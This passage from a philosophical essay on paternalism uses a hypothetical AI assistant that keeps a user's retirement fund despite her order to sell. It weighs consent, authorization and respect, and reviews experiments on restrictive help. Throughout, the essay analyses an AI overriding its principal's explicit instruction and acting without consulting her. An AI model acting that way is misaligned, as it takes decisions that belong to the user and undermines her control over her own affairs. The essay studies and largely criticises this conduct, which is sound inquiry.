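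*Value of Information* (2026) proposes a general version of this rule for AI agents. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its decision, subtracts the burden of asking, and asks the question if the result is positive. In Dana's case, the improvement is 0.46 − *r*.

We can also calculate *r* for the two systems that held her fund. Assume that a message would correct errors due to stale news or ambiguous wording, but not faulty reasoning. For System 1, which mostly suspected stale news, *r* is about 0.04, so it should ask unless a question costs more than 0.42, or $420. For System 2, which mostly suspected faulty reasoning, *r* is about 0.43, so it should ask unless a question costs more than about 0.03. Even System 2 should therefore ask if a question costs 0.01. An assistant that considered asking at that cost and declined would have to expect an informed Dana to do even worse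 than System 2 expects.

But this depends on the assistant being unsure. If it were 98% certain that Dana would prefer to hold, holding without asking would have an expected loss of only 0.02. Not asking would then make sense even if *r* were just over 0.01, and predicting that someone will make one error in a hundred is hardly an insult. This is why Fred's friend can hand him box B without discussing it. When a helper is this confident, we learn more by asking why it is so sure than by asking why it didn't consult the person.

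The calculation also assumes that the assistant considered asking, and it may not have. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) found that ordinary reasoning agents failed to adapt their questions to the situation and asked fewer clarifying questions as their reasoning effort increased. So an assistant might not consult Dana because of a flaw in its design, and a human helper might not consult her because he thinks the decision is his to make. She could resent his not asking, but it wouldn't show that he doubted her competence.

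### Testing the innocent reasons for not asking

In Mill's case, the person isn't consulted because there is no time. Suppose Dana sends her order and boards a plane, and the market closes in two minutes. The assistant has to decide without her. Holding is easier to undo, because she can still sell tomorrow, while selling would cost her the $2,000 fee. To test whether urgency was the reason, we can check whether the assistant told her once she landed, and whether it caused the emergency by ignoring the order until the last minute.

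Incapacity can be an equally innocent reason for not consulting someone. Enoch describes an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion. The doctor knows that she can't answer, but that isn't evidence of how well she would choose if she were awake. Dana would be in a similar position if she had sent her order and was under anaesthetic when the fund made its announcement.

George Tsai's *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships* describes a patient who agrees to one treatment but not to another. Her doctor thinks her choice is imprudent and may give her the second treatment while she is under anaesthetic. She can't object then, but she has already made her choice. So we should check whether the person had an earlier chance to speak and whether the helper chose a moment when she couldn't. If the assistant says Dana was too frightened to be worth asking, it may be right, but that reason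 is itself a negative judgment of her.

Sparing someone constant questions is a good reason not to ask when little is at stake. At a penalty of 0.01 each, a hundred questions are as bad as one wrong outcome. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents working on several tasks for the same person. If an agent finds missing information itself, the person is free to help with the other tasks. But the paper also notes that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that uncertainty gives people most reason to ask when mistakes are serious, which supports asking about $100,000 of retirement savings. An assistant that regularly asks Dana which font she prefers can't plausibly claim that it held her fund without telling her just to spare her a question.

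It may also be reasonable to act first if the person can easily correct the result. *Rational Clarification* describes a method for weighing the value of each question. By that measure, asking was not always efficient when users could easily correct the assistant afterwards. Dana could easily correct her assistant by repeating the order, but only if she knew the assistant hadn't carried it out.

Some experiences, like the taste of pineapple, can't be conveyed in words, and in those cases *r* may be high without any doubt about the person's ability. This can explain why describing a wet week on a sailing boat wouldn't change Dana's mind, but the assistant could still suggest that she rent a boat before selling the fund. The assistant hasn't had the experience either. If it learned what it is like from other people's accounts, it could show her those accounts. If it thinks she would foolishly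 dismiss them, it doubts her reasoning.

If Dana had said that she wanted no messages until Friday, the assistant would also have a respectful reason for not asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) examines how to train assistants to ask questions that require no more effort than users choose to give. We should still check whether Dana meant her request to cover something this important. Her request also doesn't explain why the assistant held the fund, since selling it wouldn't have disturbed her either. If she had also told the assistant to use its own judgment while she was away, it would have her permission to hold the fund.

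A helper can have a good reason for not asking the person and still act out of distrust. If Dana is on a plane, System 1 and System 2 have the same excuse for not consulting her, but System 2 still holds the fund because it doubts her reasoning. In such cases, we have to go back to what the helper believed caused her error.

In other cases, none of these reasons applies. Tsai mentions someone who doesn't tell a roommate that her abusive ex-boyfriend has come to see her, for fear that she will get back together with him. Telling her would take a few seconds. The helper withholds the fact because of what the roommate might do if she knew it, so her lack of information can't be the reason for not telling her. Even if the fear is well founded, it is a doubt about how well she would look after herself.

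### When giving reasons comes from distrust

In *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014), Tsai argued that offering someone reasons can be paternalistic when the persuader distrusts her capacity to recognize or weigh the reasons that bear on her good. Informing Dana, which has so far looked like the respectful alternative to overriding her, could therefore be paternalistic too.

Galley quotes Tsai's main example, in which Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. Her father, Peter, wants her to choose law and thinks she won't consider everything she should. She still has a month to decide when he presents her with income statistics, placement data and testimonials about both professions. He isn't open to persuasion himself. On Tsai's account, Peter treats her paternalistically because he acts out of distrust, conveys that distrust to her, and intrudes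 on deliberation she should be able to do for herself.

Galley replies that all persuasion involves a little distrust, since there is no reason to persuade someone whom you trust completely to reach the right conclusion. He objects to Peter's behaviour because of the amount of evidence, the timing, and Peter's refusal to listen to Claire's reasons. He would find it less troubling if Peter thought only that Claire might have missed a particular article. This reply seems too strong if it also covers passing on a fact. The assistant can tell Dana about the new charge while trusting her completely to decide what to do about it.

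*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees with Tsai that such persuasion can be disrespectful, but holds that the objectionable cases are wrong because they go against the person's will. On that view, sending Dana more arguments after she had asked not to receive any could wrong her even if the sender thought highly of her judgment. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic, that is because it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of what she will know or believe.

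Tsai's argument shows that a helper can inform someone and still distrust her judgment. If Dana's assistant sent her twenty articles about panic selling before it agreed to sell, it might have a very low opinion of her. But if it then sold the fund as she asked, it would not have replaced her decision with its own estimate. The inference from an unexplained failure to ask concerns helpers that do override someone, so Tsai's argument doesn't weaken it. Dana's case also differs from Claire's because Dana has already decided, so a short message about the new charge wouldn't interrupt her deliberation.

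Tact might explain why an assistant said nothing to Dana, but it doesn't explain why the assistant kept the fund. The assistant might say it didn't want to imply that she hadn't done her homework, and people do hold back advice for such reasons. Galley accepts several innocent reasons for David's silence, such as Rebecca being busy with six tables of football fans, but when David says nothing, Rebecca's decision still stands. An assistant worried about condescending to Dana can likewise say nothing and sell the fund.

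## Testing the claim that idealization shows respect

Dana's assistant might deny that it thought badly of her and add that it held her fund out of respect. People who act on idealized preferences often say this, but they can mean that the person would have agreed, that the person had asked for it, that they kept their own values out of the decision, or that they were loyal to the purpose of the person's order. For each motive, we need to ask whether a helper with no doubts about Dana's abilities could act on it, and whether doing so would actually respect her.

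### Hypothetical consent

Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a blood transfusion. In Enoch's example, the patient is unconscious and can't consent, but it seems to matter that she would have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch gives two reasons to doubt that this can matter.

One argument is that consent is a power, and a power changes nothing until someone uses it. Water that would have been available under other conditions doesn't relieve a person's thirst. In *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, Lillehammer gives the example of students who raid his bookshelf while he is at a conference. He might have lent them the books if they had asked, but that doesn't excuse the raid.

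The other reason is what Enoch calls the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it runs as follows:

1. The transfusion is permissible in virtue of her hypothetical consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as wanting to go on living.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive, so whatever holds in virtue of her consent also holds in virtue of the reasons for it.
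4. Therefore the transfusion is permissible in virtue of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore her hypothetical consent contributes nothing to the justification.

Enoch accepts the first four steps for the sake of argument and rejects the last. He compares consent with solubility. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If any of them would have produced the same biological effect, the substance's solubility explains the effect better than its particular structure does. Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, because she loves life, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in each case, what matters is that she would consent.

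This reply works better for some idealizations than for others. We don't care why the man at the bridge would turn back if he knew it was unsafe, only that he would. But Enoch suspects that the reply fails when the condition is "if he were rational", at least if being rational means responding to good reasons, because we are then asking about the reasons themselves. When Dana has missed the news, the assistant can say that she would keep the fund, whatever her aims are. It can't say this so easily about the wiser Dana who gives up the sailing boat. If "wiser" means giving security its proper weight, her agreement only repeats the assistant's opinion that security matters more than boats.

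Enoch still has to show that hypothetical consent does matter. He imagines a second unconscious patient, a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids transfusions, and a third who is terrified of needles. Both would refuse if they were awake. He thinks a doctor may treat the frightened patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because her religion is part of how she thinks of herself. She wants to have the desires it gives her, while the frightened patient would gladly be rid of his fear. Enoch considers treating her against such a deep commitment an assault on her self. The difference doesn't depend on her refusal being more rational, since we can suppose that full rationality would cure her of her religion and him of his fear.

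We want autonomy partly so that our lives fit our deep commitments. Enoch calls this concern nonalienation. Hypothetical consent can serve it if the imagined conditions bring out what the person identifies with and filter out what she would disown.

But we also want what Enoch calls sovereignty, the final say over some matters. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends his autonomy, even though he has no deep commitment to salt. It doesn't help her to point out that he would have decided differently under better conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy our concern for nonalienation but not our concern for sovereignty.

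Unlike the unconscious patient, Dana has made a decision that the assistant would be overriding. Her hypothetical consent can show at most that keeping the fund fits her commitments, and whether it fits them doesn't depend on whether the assistant judges her competence negatively. If she panics and hates how fear takes over her decisions, keeping the fund fits her commitments even though the assistant doubts her emotional control. If she has instead dreamed of sailing since childhood, and the assistant keeps the fund only because it expects her values to change with age, it frustrates something central to her without doubting any of her abilities.

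An idealized person can also have opinions about being overridden. Enoch mentions a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. So anyone who appeals to an informed, calm Dana should ask both whether she would keep the fund and whether she would want the assistant to keep it when the actual Dana had ordered a sale. She might think the order foolish and still want the assistant to follow it, in which case a helper that respects her idealized preferences about how others treat her should sell.

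### Authorization

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths. He told his crew to tie him to the mast, and to tie him tighter if he begged them to let him go. *Paternalism, respect and dialogue* (Kim, 2023) doesn't count this as paternalism, because the crew were carrying out their leader's wishes. The negative judgment of Ulysses's willpower in the story is his own. The crew, who had wax in their ears in Homer's version, could follow the order without forming any opinion of how well he would resist.

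They might have agreed with him that he was too weak to resist. To find out whose judgment they acted on, we can ask whether they would still have tied him if they had thought him strong enough. If so, they were acting on his judgment; otherwise, they were acting on their own.

Dana's standing instruction to ignore any order to sell during a crash would work the same way if it named a definite trigger, such as a 10% fall in the market. The assistant could then check the market without assessing Dana or estimating her idealized preference. Following the instruction therefore isn't really a substitution, so it can't refute the implication claim.

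If she had instead said, "Ignore me when I'm panicking," the assistant would have to decide whether she was panicking today, and deciding that she was would be a negative judgment in Quong's sense. But she would have asked it to make that judgment, just as a singer asks her teacher to tell her when she is flat. Such a request can make a substitution respectful even though the substitution still involves a negative judgment.

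The usual mistake is to assume more permission than Dana gave. We should check whether she gave it, whether it covers an order like this one, and how she can withdraw it. Ulysses told his crew what to do when he begged to be released. If Dana didn't specify how she could withdraw her permission, her order today may be her way of doing so. A box she ticked when she installed the assistant is weak evidence of permission, since Lillehammer observes that some consent people give online is little more than "going through the motions". And if the assistant says only that she would have given permission, it is relying on hypothetical consent again, which can't give the assistant the final say.

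### Restraint about one's own values

A helper may use another person's standards because he distrusts his own ideas about what makes a life good. Enoch discusses a doctor who withholds a transfusion from an unconscious Christian Scientist because she would have refused it, though he sees no merit in her religion's teaching. This motive is respectful and requires no opinion about her competence.

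Once a person has given an order, restraint explains which standards a helper should use if he decides in her place, but not why he should decide in her place. If he merely distrusted his own view of the good, he could follow her order. Dana's assistant must also be confident that her order will defeat her aims. Someone can consistently be modest about ends and confident about means. An accountant, for example, can tell a client that he is overpaying his tax without having an opinion on how he should spend the money. But the assistant's confidence about means might still rest on a doubt about Dana's reasoning.

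We can test whether the restraint is genuine by looking at orders where the helper's values conflict with the person's. Suppose the assistant's makers built it to favour saving, and every time it has overridden Dana, it has made her save more. The imagined Dana's values may then come from the makers. If the assistant had once booked her an expensive sailing course because it thought she would want one, that would be some evidence that it uses her standards.

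### Fidelity to the point of a request

Lillehammer imagines giving a student permission to take "some" of his books. In formal logic, "some" is consistent with "all", but the student may not take them all. Consent always relies on shared expectations about what the words cover. A student who takes two books has interpreted the permission correctly, without substituting anything for it.

Fidelity becomes substitution when the person meant exactly what she said but the order no longer serves its purpose. Dana meant "sell", but the announcement removed her reason for selling. If the assistant couldn't reach her first and keeps the fund for that reason, this is about as clear a counterexample as we are likely to find to the claim that acting on someone's idealized preferences implies a negative judgment of their competence.

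This motive can respect her sovereignty, within limits. Enoch discusses a composer whose score seems to contain a mistake. If we correct it, we arguably respect her sovereignty over the piece as well as her deeper commitments. But if she insists that the note is right, we can no longer say that changing it respects her sovereignty, though we might still claim to be loyal to her commitments. Likewise, once Dana has read the announcement and repeated her order, the assistant can't defend keeping the fund as obedience to what she really meant.

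A helper can also misuse fidelity to a person's purpose by describing that purpose too broadly. Dana wanted to sell so that she would pay lower charges. She wanted lower charges to get a larger pension, and a larger pension to have a good life. An assistant serving the first purpose can depart from her words only when the charges change, but one serving the last can do almost anything. The safest purpose to use is the one she would give if asked why she was selling. Even then, the assistant may not know all her reasons. If she also disliked the fund's tobacco investments, she would have had a reason to sell even with the lower charge.

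### Treating a person's will as decisive

The assistant may think highly of Dana, use her standards and reach the right answer, yet still fail to respect her. Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains why with a medical case. Bob needs a feeding tube after a stroke. He is competent and understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it. His doctor weighs his refusal along with everything else that affects his good and concludes that he would be better off without the operation. When she tells him that she has decided against surgery because he doesn't want it, Bob objects that the decision was not hers to make.

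The doctor did what Bob wanted because he wanted it. Groll thinks she still disrespected his will, because she treated it as substantially decisive, meaning that it outweighed the other considerations about his good. She should have treated it as structurally decisive, meaning that it excluded those considerations. A competent patient's refusal works like an order, and the doctor should not first check whether following it would be good for him.

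Substantial decisiveness is appropriate for another patient, Carl, who needs the same tube and also refuses it. Carl is confused about where he is, suspects his doctor of conspiring against him, and has never been competent to make such decisions. His refusal doesn't bind anyone, but the person deciding for him may conclude that he shouldn't have the operation, perhaps because forcing it on him would do more harm than good. Groll suggests that having some control over his life may also be part of what is good for Carl.

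Groll supports the distinction by comparing orders with testimony. If you know a statement is false, an expert's assertion gives you no reason to believe it. But if someone with the right to instruct you gives you a pointless order, you may still have a reason to obey. In the probability calculations for Dana's fund, her order counted as testimony to be weighed against her record. On Groll's view, that is the wrong way to treat a competent adult's order about her own money. System 1 made this mistake even though its decision didn't depend on any doubt about her reasoning. It would have made the same mistake if the calculation had favored selling.

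Someone can even give a person exactly what he wants without respecting his will. Groll describes Sabina, who pays off her friend Ernest's debt without considering what he wants. Ernest has been hoping she would pay it. Sabina needn't think Ernest is bad with money, but she has treated the decision as if it were hers.

Darwall similarly holds that the wrong of paternalism consists in ignoring people's authority over their own lives, and that this authority doesn't depend on how well they would use it. Paternalism is therefore a failure of recognition respect, not appraisal respect. Humphries (2021) argues that recognition respect consists mainly in standing in certain social relations to others, not in how they see us. If so, the assistant can't give Dana recognition respect by admiring her. If she can sell only when the assistant agrees, she depends on its agreement however highly it thinks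 of her.

A defender of idealization can reply that an order settles only the question the person was answering. Dana decided whether to leave a fund that charged 1%, and nobody had asked her about a fund that charged 0.4%. An assistant that waits to tell her about the lower fee is trying to find out what she wills and do it. This is a good reply, but it justifies only a pause until she answers the new question.

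Authority over one's own good also doesn't entitle a person to everything she asks for. Bob can refuse surgery, but he can't demand it if the doctor has reasons not to operate that are unrelated to his good. Similarly, an assistant that declined to sell because the sale was illegal wouldn't be ignoring Dana's authority over her own good.

Groll's own examples raise a harder problem. Eleanor owns a company and is considering a ban on trans fats in its cafeteria, purely for her employees' health. She surveys them, they unanimously oppose it without very good reasons, and she introduces it anyway. Zella's employees ask her for the same ban for their health. She agrees it would be good for them and introduces it, but doesn't think she needs their permission. Neither owner treats the employees' will as structurally decisive. If that were enough to wrong them, Zella would be as much at fault as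 Eleanor, but most people would think Zella did nothing wrong.

Groll therefore prefers to say that paternalism toward a competent person is impermissible when the helper acts partly because she thinks the person is unlikely to exercise sound judgment. This makes the account depend again on a judgment about competence, so it doesn't straightforwardly support the view that overriding a person is disrespectful whatever the helper thinks of her. But his condition is weaker than Quong's. The helper need only think that she is judging better in this case, perhaps because she noticed something the other person missed. Groll is also unsure whether this account should replace the appeal to authority or add to it, and he grants that authority gives the more intuitive explanation when someone clearly has the right to decide. Dana clearly has that right over her own fund, but it is less clear that employees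 have it over a cafeteria menu.

Respect may also require more than recognizing a person's authority. Bengtson and Pedersen argue in *Affirmative Action, Paternalism, and Respect* that affirmative action is typically disrespectful to intended beneficiaries who oppose it, but that failing to introduce it can also be disrespectful to them, because it doesn't adequately recognize their moral worth. Something similar may be true between individuals. If Dana's assistant knew about the announcement and sold her fund without mentioning it, it would have followed her order, but she could fairly say that it didn't care what happened to her.

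### Choosing among idealizations

Kim's objection to idealization is instead that whoever chooses the ideal conditions imposes their own ranking of values. The main example is Jim, a professional boxer whom Kim bases on Loïc Wacquant's study of boxers on the South Side of Chicago. Those boxers knew well that their trade exploited them. They carried on because they expected exploitation in any job and liked not having to ingratiate themselves with a boss. Each also believed he would be the exception who became rich and famous.

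Some experts want to ban boxing and say that an ideally rational Jim would agree. Kim imagines this ideal Jim the way Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice. Ideal Jim knows general facts about the world but not how poor he is, how much pain he can stand or whether he enjoys risk. He might choose a ban to protect himself from his own foolishness. It would be just as rational to keep boxing legal, since he may turn out to love it and needn't box if he doesn't. The experts can claim he would choose the ban only by ranking safety above having more options, and they would need a separate justification for any principle they used to choose that ranking.

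If this argument is right, idealization can be disrespectful without implying a negative judgment of the person's competence. An official could impose their own preference for safety on Jim while thinking that he reasons perfectly well.

One reply is that this ideal Jim lacks everything that makes him Jim. A friend who wondered what Jim would want on reflection would imagine him knowing more about his own life, not less. Kim anticipates this reply and considers idealizations that fit the person's own tastes and stable traits. But it is then difficult to decide which traits to keep. Jim's willingness to take risks may be part of his character, or he may not appreciate the danger, and Kim thinks there is no independent way to test which is true.

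Enoch's idea of endorsement suggests a way to decide which of Jim's traits to keep in the idealization. We can ask whether he wants to be someone who takes such risks. If he is proud of taking them, we keep that trait. If he wishes he could stop, we can leave it out, like the fear of needles. The decision then depends on Jim's own attitudes, and the helper doesn't have to rank safety against freedom. A critic could object that Jim may be proud only because he grew up around people who glorified violence. That is possible, but we could suspect anyone's values in the same way, including the critic's, and the suspicion gives us no reason to prefer the helper's ranking to Jim's.

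The choice of idealization also matters only when different idealizations give different answers. Any sensible one gives Fred box B. We can therefore test a substitution by varying the conditions a little. The assistant could imagine what Dana would choose if she had the news, if she had the news and a night's sleep, and if she had a record of her past decisions in front of her. If she would keep the fund in all three cases, the assistant hasn't imposed anything by choosing one of them. If her answers would differ, and nothing in her own commitments favours one, the assistant has made the choice for her.

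### Dialogue as an alternative

Kim's own proposal is to talk to people. When someone says what is good for her, she is making a claim that could be right or wrong. Treating her as an equal means asking for her reasons, trying to see why they make sense to her, and being ready to learn that she is right. Kim therefore thinks that accepting whatever people say about their own interests can be as dismissive as overruling them, since we also go along with small children when we don't expect them to make sense.

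Starting an unrequested conversation about someone's affairs for her own good is still paternalistic on Kim's definition. But it is compatible with respect, because competent people also make mistakes. A brother who worries about his sister's boyfriend and suggests talking about it over coffee may think that she generally runs her life very well. *Autonomy, Respect, and Joint Deliberation* argues that people can sometimes establish or recover their autonomy only with other people's help, which is another reason to welcome such conversations. If Dana is panicking, a half-hour conversation might restore the self-control that the assistant doubted.

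The comparison with humouring a child seems too strong. A waiter who brings a customer soup without asking why she wants it treats her lunch as her own business, and few people would call that dismissive. Being questioned about a choice can also be a burden. Kim concedes that once someone questions Jim about boxing, he may feel he has to keep justifying himself to prove he is in his right mind. If Dana has to win the argument before her assistant will sell, her authority over the fund depends on how well she argues.

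Consulting people doesn't have to be a test of this kind. Lillehammer asks why we should seek consent from people who are likely to choose badly, and several of his answers don't depend on how well they choose. Asking someone may slow the loss of her ability to decide for herself, or it may acknowledge her as a member of the family. So the assistant can have a reason to ask Dana, and can wrong her by not asking, whether it expects a good answer or a poor one.

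Dialogue can't replace idealization altogether, because the unconscious patient can't take part in it and her doctor still has to consider what she would want. Conversations can also end in disagreement. Kim denies that the right to autonomy always trumps other values but accepts that people have a basic right to act against their own interests, so Kim's view leaves unclear what should happen when Dana has listened, answered and still wants to sell. Her decision clearly stands on the views of Groll and Darwall.

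### Judging respect separately from competence

We should therefore judge whether the assistant respected Dana separately from whether it doubted her competence. Respect depends on whether its act fitted commitments she endorses and whether it left her the final say on matters that were hers to decide. Suppose it thinks she is an excellent investor, learns that she missed the announcement, correctly estimates that she would keep the fund, and keeps it without telling her, although she is sitting by her phone. It has kept to her commitments and hasn't doubted her ability, but it has taken a decision that was hers. Suppose instead that she had asked it to stop her when she panicked. If it stopped her today because it thought she was panicking, she would have much less to complain about. Finding that the assistant made no negative judgment would count against the implication claim, but it wouldn't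 settle whether the assistant respected her.

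## Checking how people who override others, and those overridden, see competence

A helper could keep Dana's fund without doubting any of her abilities, but that doesn't show how often real helpers have no such doubts. If nearly everyone who overrides other people doubts their competence, Dana has some reason to suspect that a helper doubts hers, even before he explains himself. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on people who intervene in others' choices, and on how people feel about help they didn't ask for.

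Before using one of these experiments to judge a case, we should check whether the experimenters measured what helpers believed about someone's competence, why helpers acted, or only how someone reacted. We should also check whose idea of the person's good the helper was following. A donor who sends food instead of cash usually chooses the food by his own standards, so we may learn a lot about paternalism from his behaviour but very little about idealized preferences.

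### Whether people restrict those they think less capable

In the nine experiments of *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017) compared help that limits the recipient's choices, such as food, with help that leaves them open, such as cash. They measured beliefs about competence directly. In one questionnaire, they asked whether the recipients had self-control, thought before they acted and knew what was good for them. These traits are close to Quong's list of rationality, willpower and emotional control.

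In one experiment, 202 Americans read statistics about an unnamed African country. Some read that 14% of its people were illiterate and others that 86% were literate, and the rest of the list gave the same facts in similarly unflattering or flattering terms. Readers of the flattering version rated the people much more capable, at 1.25 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −0.74 among the other readers. Each participant could then keep a 25-cent bonus or share it between GiveDirectly, a charity that gives poor people cash, and the Red Cross, which typically gives goods. Readers of the flattering version gave about 2 cents more to GiveDirectly than to the Red Cross, while the other readers gave about 1 cent less to GiveDirectly than to the Red Cross. The experimenters also varied how badly the people needed money, which affected how much participants gave in total but had no significant effect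 on which charity they favoured.

The three-cent difference is tiny, but it is good evidence that a low opinion of people's abilities can make others less willing to let them choose, because the experimenters assigned the two versions at random and kept the facts the same.

A larger experiment took place in a Chicago museum, where 518 visitors voted on which of two charities should receive $1,000. The charity that gives cash got 46.3% of the votes after a recording that described the recipients as smart and ambitious, but 37.5% after one that described them as often illiterate and resigned. One voter explained that "most poor people don't know what to do with the money". This result is harder to interpret because one recording mentioned people who wanted to build businesses and the other mentioned people who were starving. Someone might vote to send food to starving people without thinking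 them foolish.

Schroeder and colleagues also asked people to choose between a restrictive policy, such as banning fast-food dishes high in cholesterol, and a less restrictive one, such as printing calorie counts on the menu. Among 162 participants, those choosing for the average citizen picked the restrictive policy in an average of 2.36 of 5 cases, compared with 1.77 for those choosing for themselves. Participants also rated the average citizen as less capable than themselves of things like avoiding unhealthy food and saving for retirement.

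The experimenters tested whether these ratings explained the difference in policies by calculating how much of it remained after accounting for the ratings. This is like removing the doubt about Dana's reasoning from her assistant's calculation, except that the result is an average for a whole group. The difference fell from 0.59 to 0.20, so the ratings seemed to explain most of it. But when 98 other people each chose both for themselves and for the average citizen, the difference fell only from 1.00 to 0.69, and the experimenters couldn't reliably attribute even that reduction to the ratings.

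Similarly, 150 students at the University of Chicago favoured slightly more restrictive rules for students at another university than for themselves. They also thought those students less capable, but this didn't reliably explain why they favoured stricter rules for them. Their opinions of competence did help explain why they favoured more restrictions for children than for other students. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that people must also have other reasons for restricting one another.

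These experiments therefore link restrictive help to low opinions of competence, but mostly not to idealized preferences. Nobody asked the Kenyan recipients what they would want with more information. The researchers came closest when they surveyed 171 people either shortly before or shortly after Thanksgiving dinner, when many Americans overeat. Those who answered afterwards rated their own mental capacities lower. They also thought restrictive policies against obesity would work better for them, rating these 3.99 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.50 among those who answered before dinner. A helper who restrained one of them might be acting on the person's own doubts about their willpower.

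### Whether interveners follow the other person's preferences

In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2020) had 303 participants in a Cologne laboratory decide which payments another person could choose. On one menu, the other person could take €15 in six months, or €3 today and €10 in six months, or €5 today and €1 in six months. Participants could remove options, mark them as inadvisable or write the other person a message. Someone who removes an option when he could have advised against it probably doesn't trust the other person to follow good advice.

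Participants removed the least patient option 33% of the time and the most patient option 5% of the time. In the main part of the experiment, 38% never removed anything. When participants removed something, they said in 65% of cases that the smaller menu was better for the other person, and in about a quarter that it was worse. These answers are about benefit, so we can't infer from them what participants thought of anyone's competence. Some of their comments were more revealing. One participant who removed options wrote, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Another, who left the menus alone, wrote, "I will not dictate anyone's choice, even though I have a strong opinion."

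The experimenters tested whether participants removed the impatient options because they doubted others' ability to resist immediate money. They postponed every payment by a week, since money available today may be more tempting than money available next week. If that doubt had been the reason, participants should have removed fewer options after the postponement. Participants did expect others to choose more patiently, taking about €0.23 less of the early payment, but they restricted the menus at least as much as before. They may have thought that impatient people reason badly about money whenever it arrives, which would be a negative judgment in Quong's sense. Or they may just have disapproved of impatience.

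The participants' own tastes suggest that disapproval played a large part. Ambuehl and colleagues distinguish two ways people might use themselves as a guide to others. In mistakes-projective paternalism, someone removes the options she wishes she could resist. In ideals-projective paternalism, she tries to bring other people's choices into line with her own aspirations. The first would make people who choose impatiently for themselves more restrictive, but the experimenters found that patient people were more restrictive, as the second predicts. They also found this pattern outside the laboratory's menus, since lighter drinkers gave more support to raising alcohol taxes in another jurisdiction.

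Someone who projects her mistakes doubts the other person's willpower as well as her own. Someone who projects her ideals might think the other person reasons well but from the wrong values. She may then make no negative judgment of the person's competence, but she isn't serving their idealized preference either. She could also wrongly believe that the person shares her values, since participants tended to assume that other people's choices would resemble their own. A helper can therefore sincerely say "You'd want this if you thought about it" while describing her own preferences, so it helps to ask what she would have chosen in the person's place.

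However, the participants did give some weight to other people's preferences. In another part of the experiment, they learned whether the other person described himself as patient or impatient, and whether he was happy with this or often regretted his decisions. The average limit they set on early payment was about €3.25, but they set it about €0.31 lower for impatient people who had regrets than for impatient people who were content. Regretting one's impatience suggests that one would rather choose differently, so this adjustment did follow something like the person's idealized preference. Such regret is also an admission of weakness, so a participant who acted on it probably doubted the person's willpower, but based that doubt on what the person had said about himself.

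### When the helper knows the informed preference

Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *Free to Fail?*, came closer to isolating idealization. They asked more than 14,000 Americans to make one decision each about a stranger who was choosing between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The experimenters explained that the stranger preferred the gamble because he had the odds wrong, and would prefer the $4 if he knew the real odds, so participants didn't have to guess what he would want if he were better informed. The experimenters carried out one in five of the decisions.

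The first study had 8,004 participants. Some could either impose the $4 or leave the stranger to choose. Others could either tell him the real odds or leave him to choose without knowing them. The experimenters also varied the reason for his mistake. This table shows how many participants intervened:

| Reason for the stranger's mistake | Imposed the $4 | Told him the odds |
|---|---|---|
| He calculated the odds wrongly | 33.5% | 85.9% |
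| He received wrong information | 30.0% | 87.5% |

Most people were willing to inform the stranger but not to choose for him, even though they knew what he would choose if he were informed. The people who imposed the $4 matter more for the implication claim, because they substituted the stranger's idealized preference for his expressed one. If they had done so only because they doubted his reasoning, few people should have imposed it when his only problem was wrong information, but the proportion who did was only 3.5 percentage points lower in that case. Like the rescuer at the bridge who has no interpreter, these participants had no way to tell him the odds, so we don't need distrust to explain why they didn't.

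This is the best experimental evidence that people sometimes substitute without making a negative judgment. It isn't proof, because Bartling and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought of the stranger's abilities. Some may have thought that only a fool would accept the wrong odds, or have had a low opinion of strangers in general. And one wrong calculation, like Dana's misplaced decimal point, needn't make anyone doubt a person's ability. Participants may have made no negative judgment in either case, or the same one in both.

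A second study, with 6,033 new participants, required one group to choose either the $4 or the gamble for the stranger. In this group, 69.8% chose the $4, while only 35.4% of participants who could leave the choice to him imposed it. From this difference, Bartling and colleagues estimate that about a third of people think the $4 would be better for the stranger but would still let him choose. The estimate depends on assumptions about how people decide, and it compares different groups, since no participant faced both decisions. But it suggests that many people respect someone's final say even when they think he is making a mistake.

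The other 30.2% of that group gave the stranger the gamble, although the experimenters had told them that he would prefer the $4 if he knew the odds. People who liked taking risks were more likely to do this, so some of them seem to have followed their own tastes rather than his.

### How people react to help they didn't choose

Recipients often dislike restrictive help, but their reasons can vary. Schroeder and colleagues cite older experiments in which recipients were more likely to resent donors who restricted how they could use aid, and less likely to accept such aid. Recipients may want to protect their liberty, suspect the donor's motives or feel that the help threatens their self-esteem. Only the threat to self-esteem is likely to have much to do with competence.

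The same caution applies to nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Bartling and colleagues report that majorities in various countries approve of a broad range of nudges. They also cite work by Arad and Rubinstein, among others, showing some resistance to nudges that people consider manipulative. These findings concern attitudes towards policies, and a person who resents manipulation may be objecting to being tricked, regardless of how the government judges her intelligence.

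In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) measured self-threat, the feeling that an event challenges one's sense of being good or successful. They asked 761 full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. Some imagined asking a colleague or ChatGPT for help. Others imagined that the help came unasked, in ChatGPT's case through a pop-up message that began, "Hey, let me help you with this."

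Participants found unrequested help more threatening than requested help. Those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the helper again. A second experiment, with 571 people, compared an AI system that offered help and waited for an answer with one that helped without asking. Participants found both more threatening than an AI system that helped on request, and the experimenters found no significant difference between the first two.

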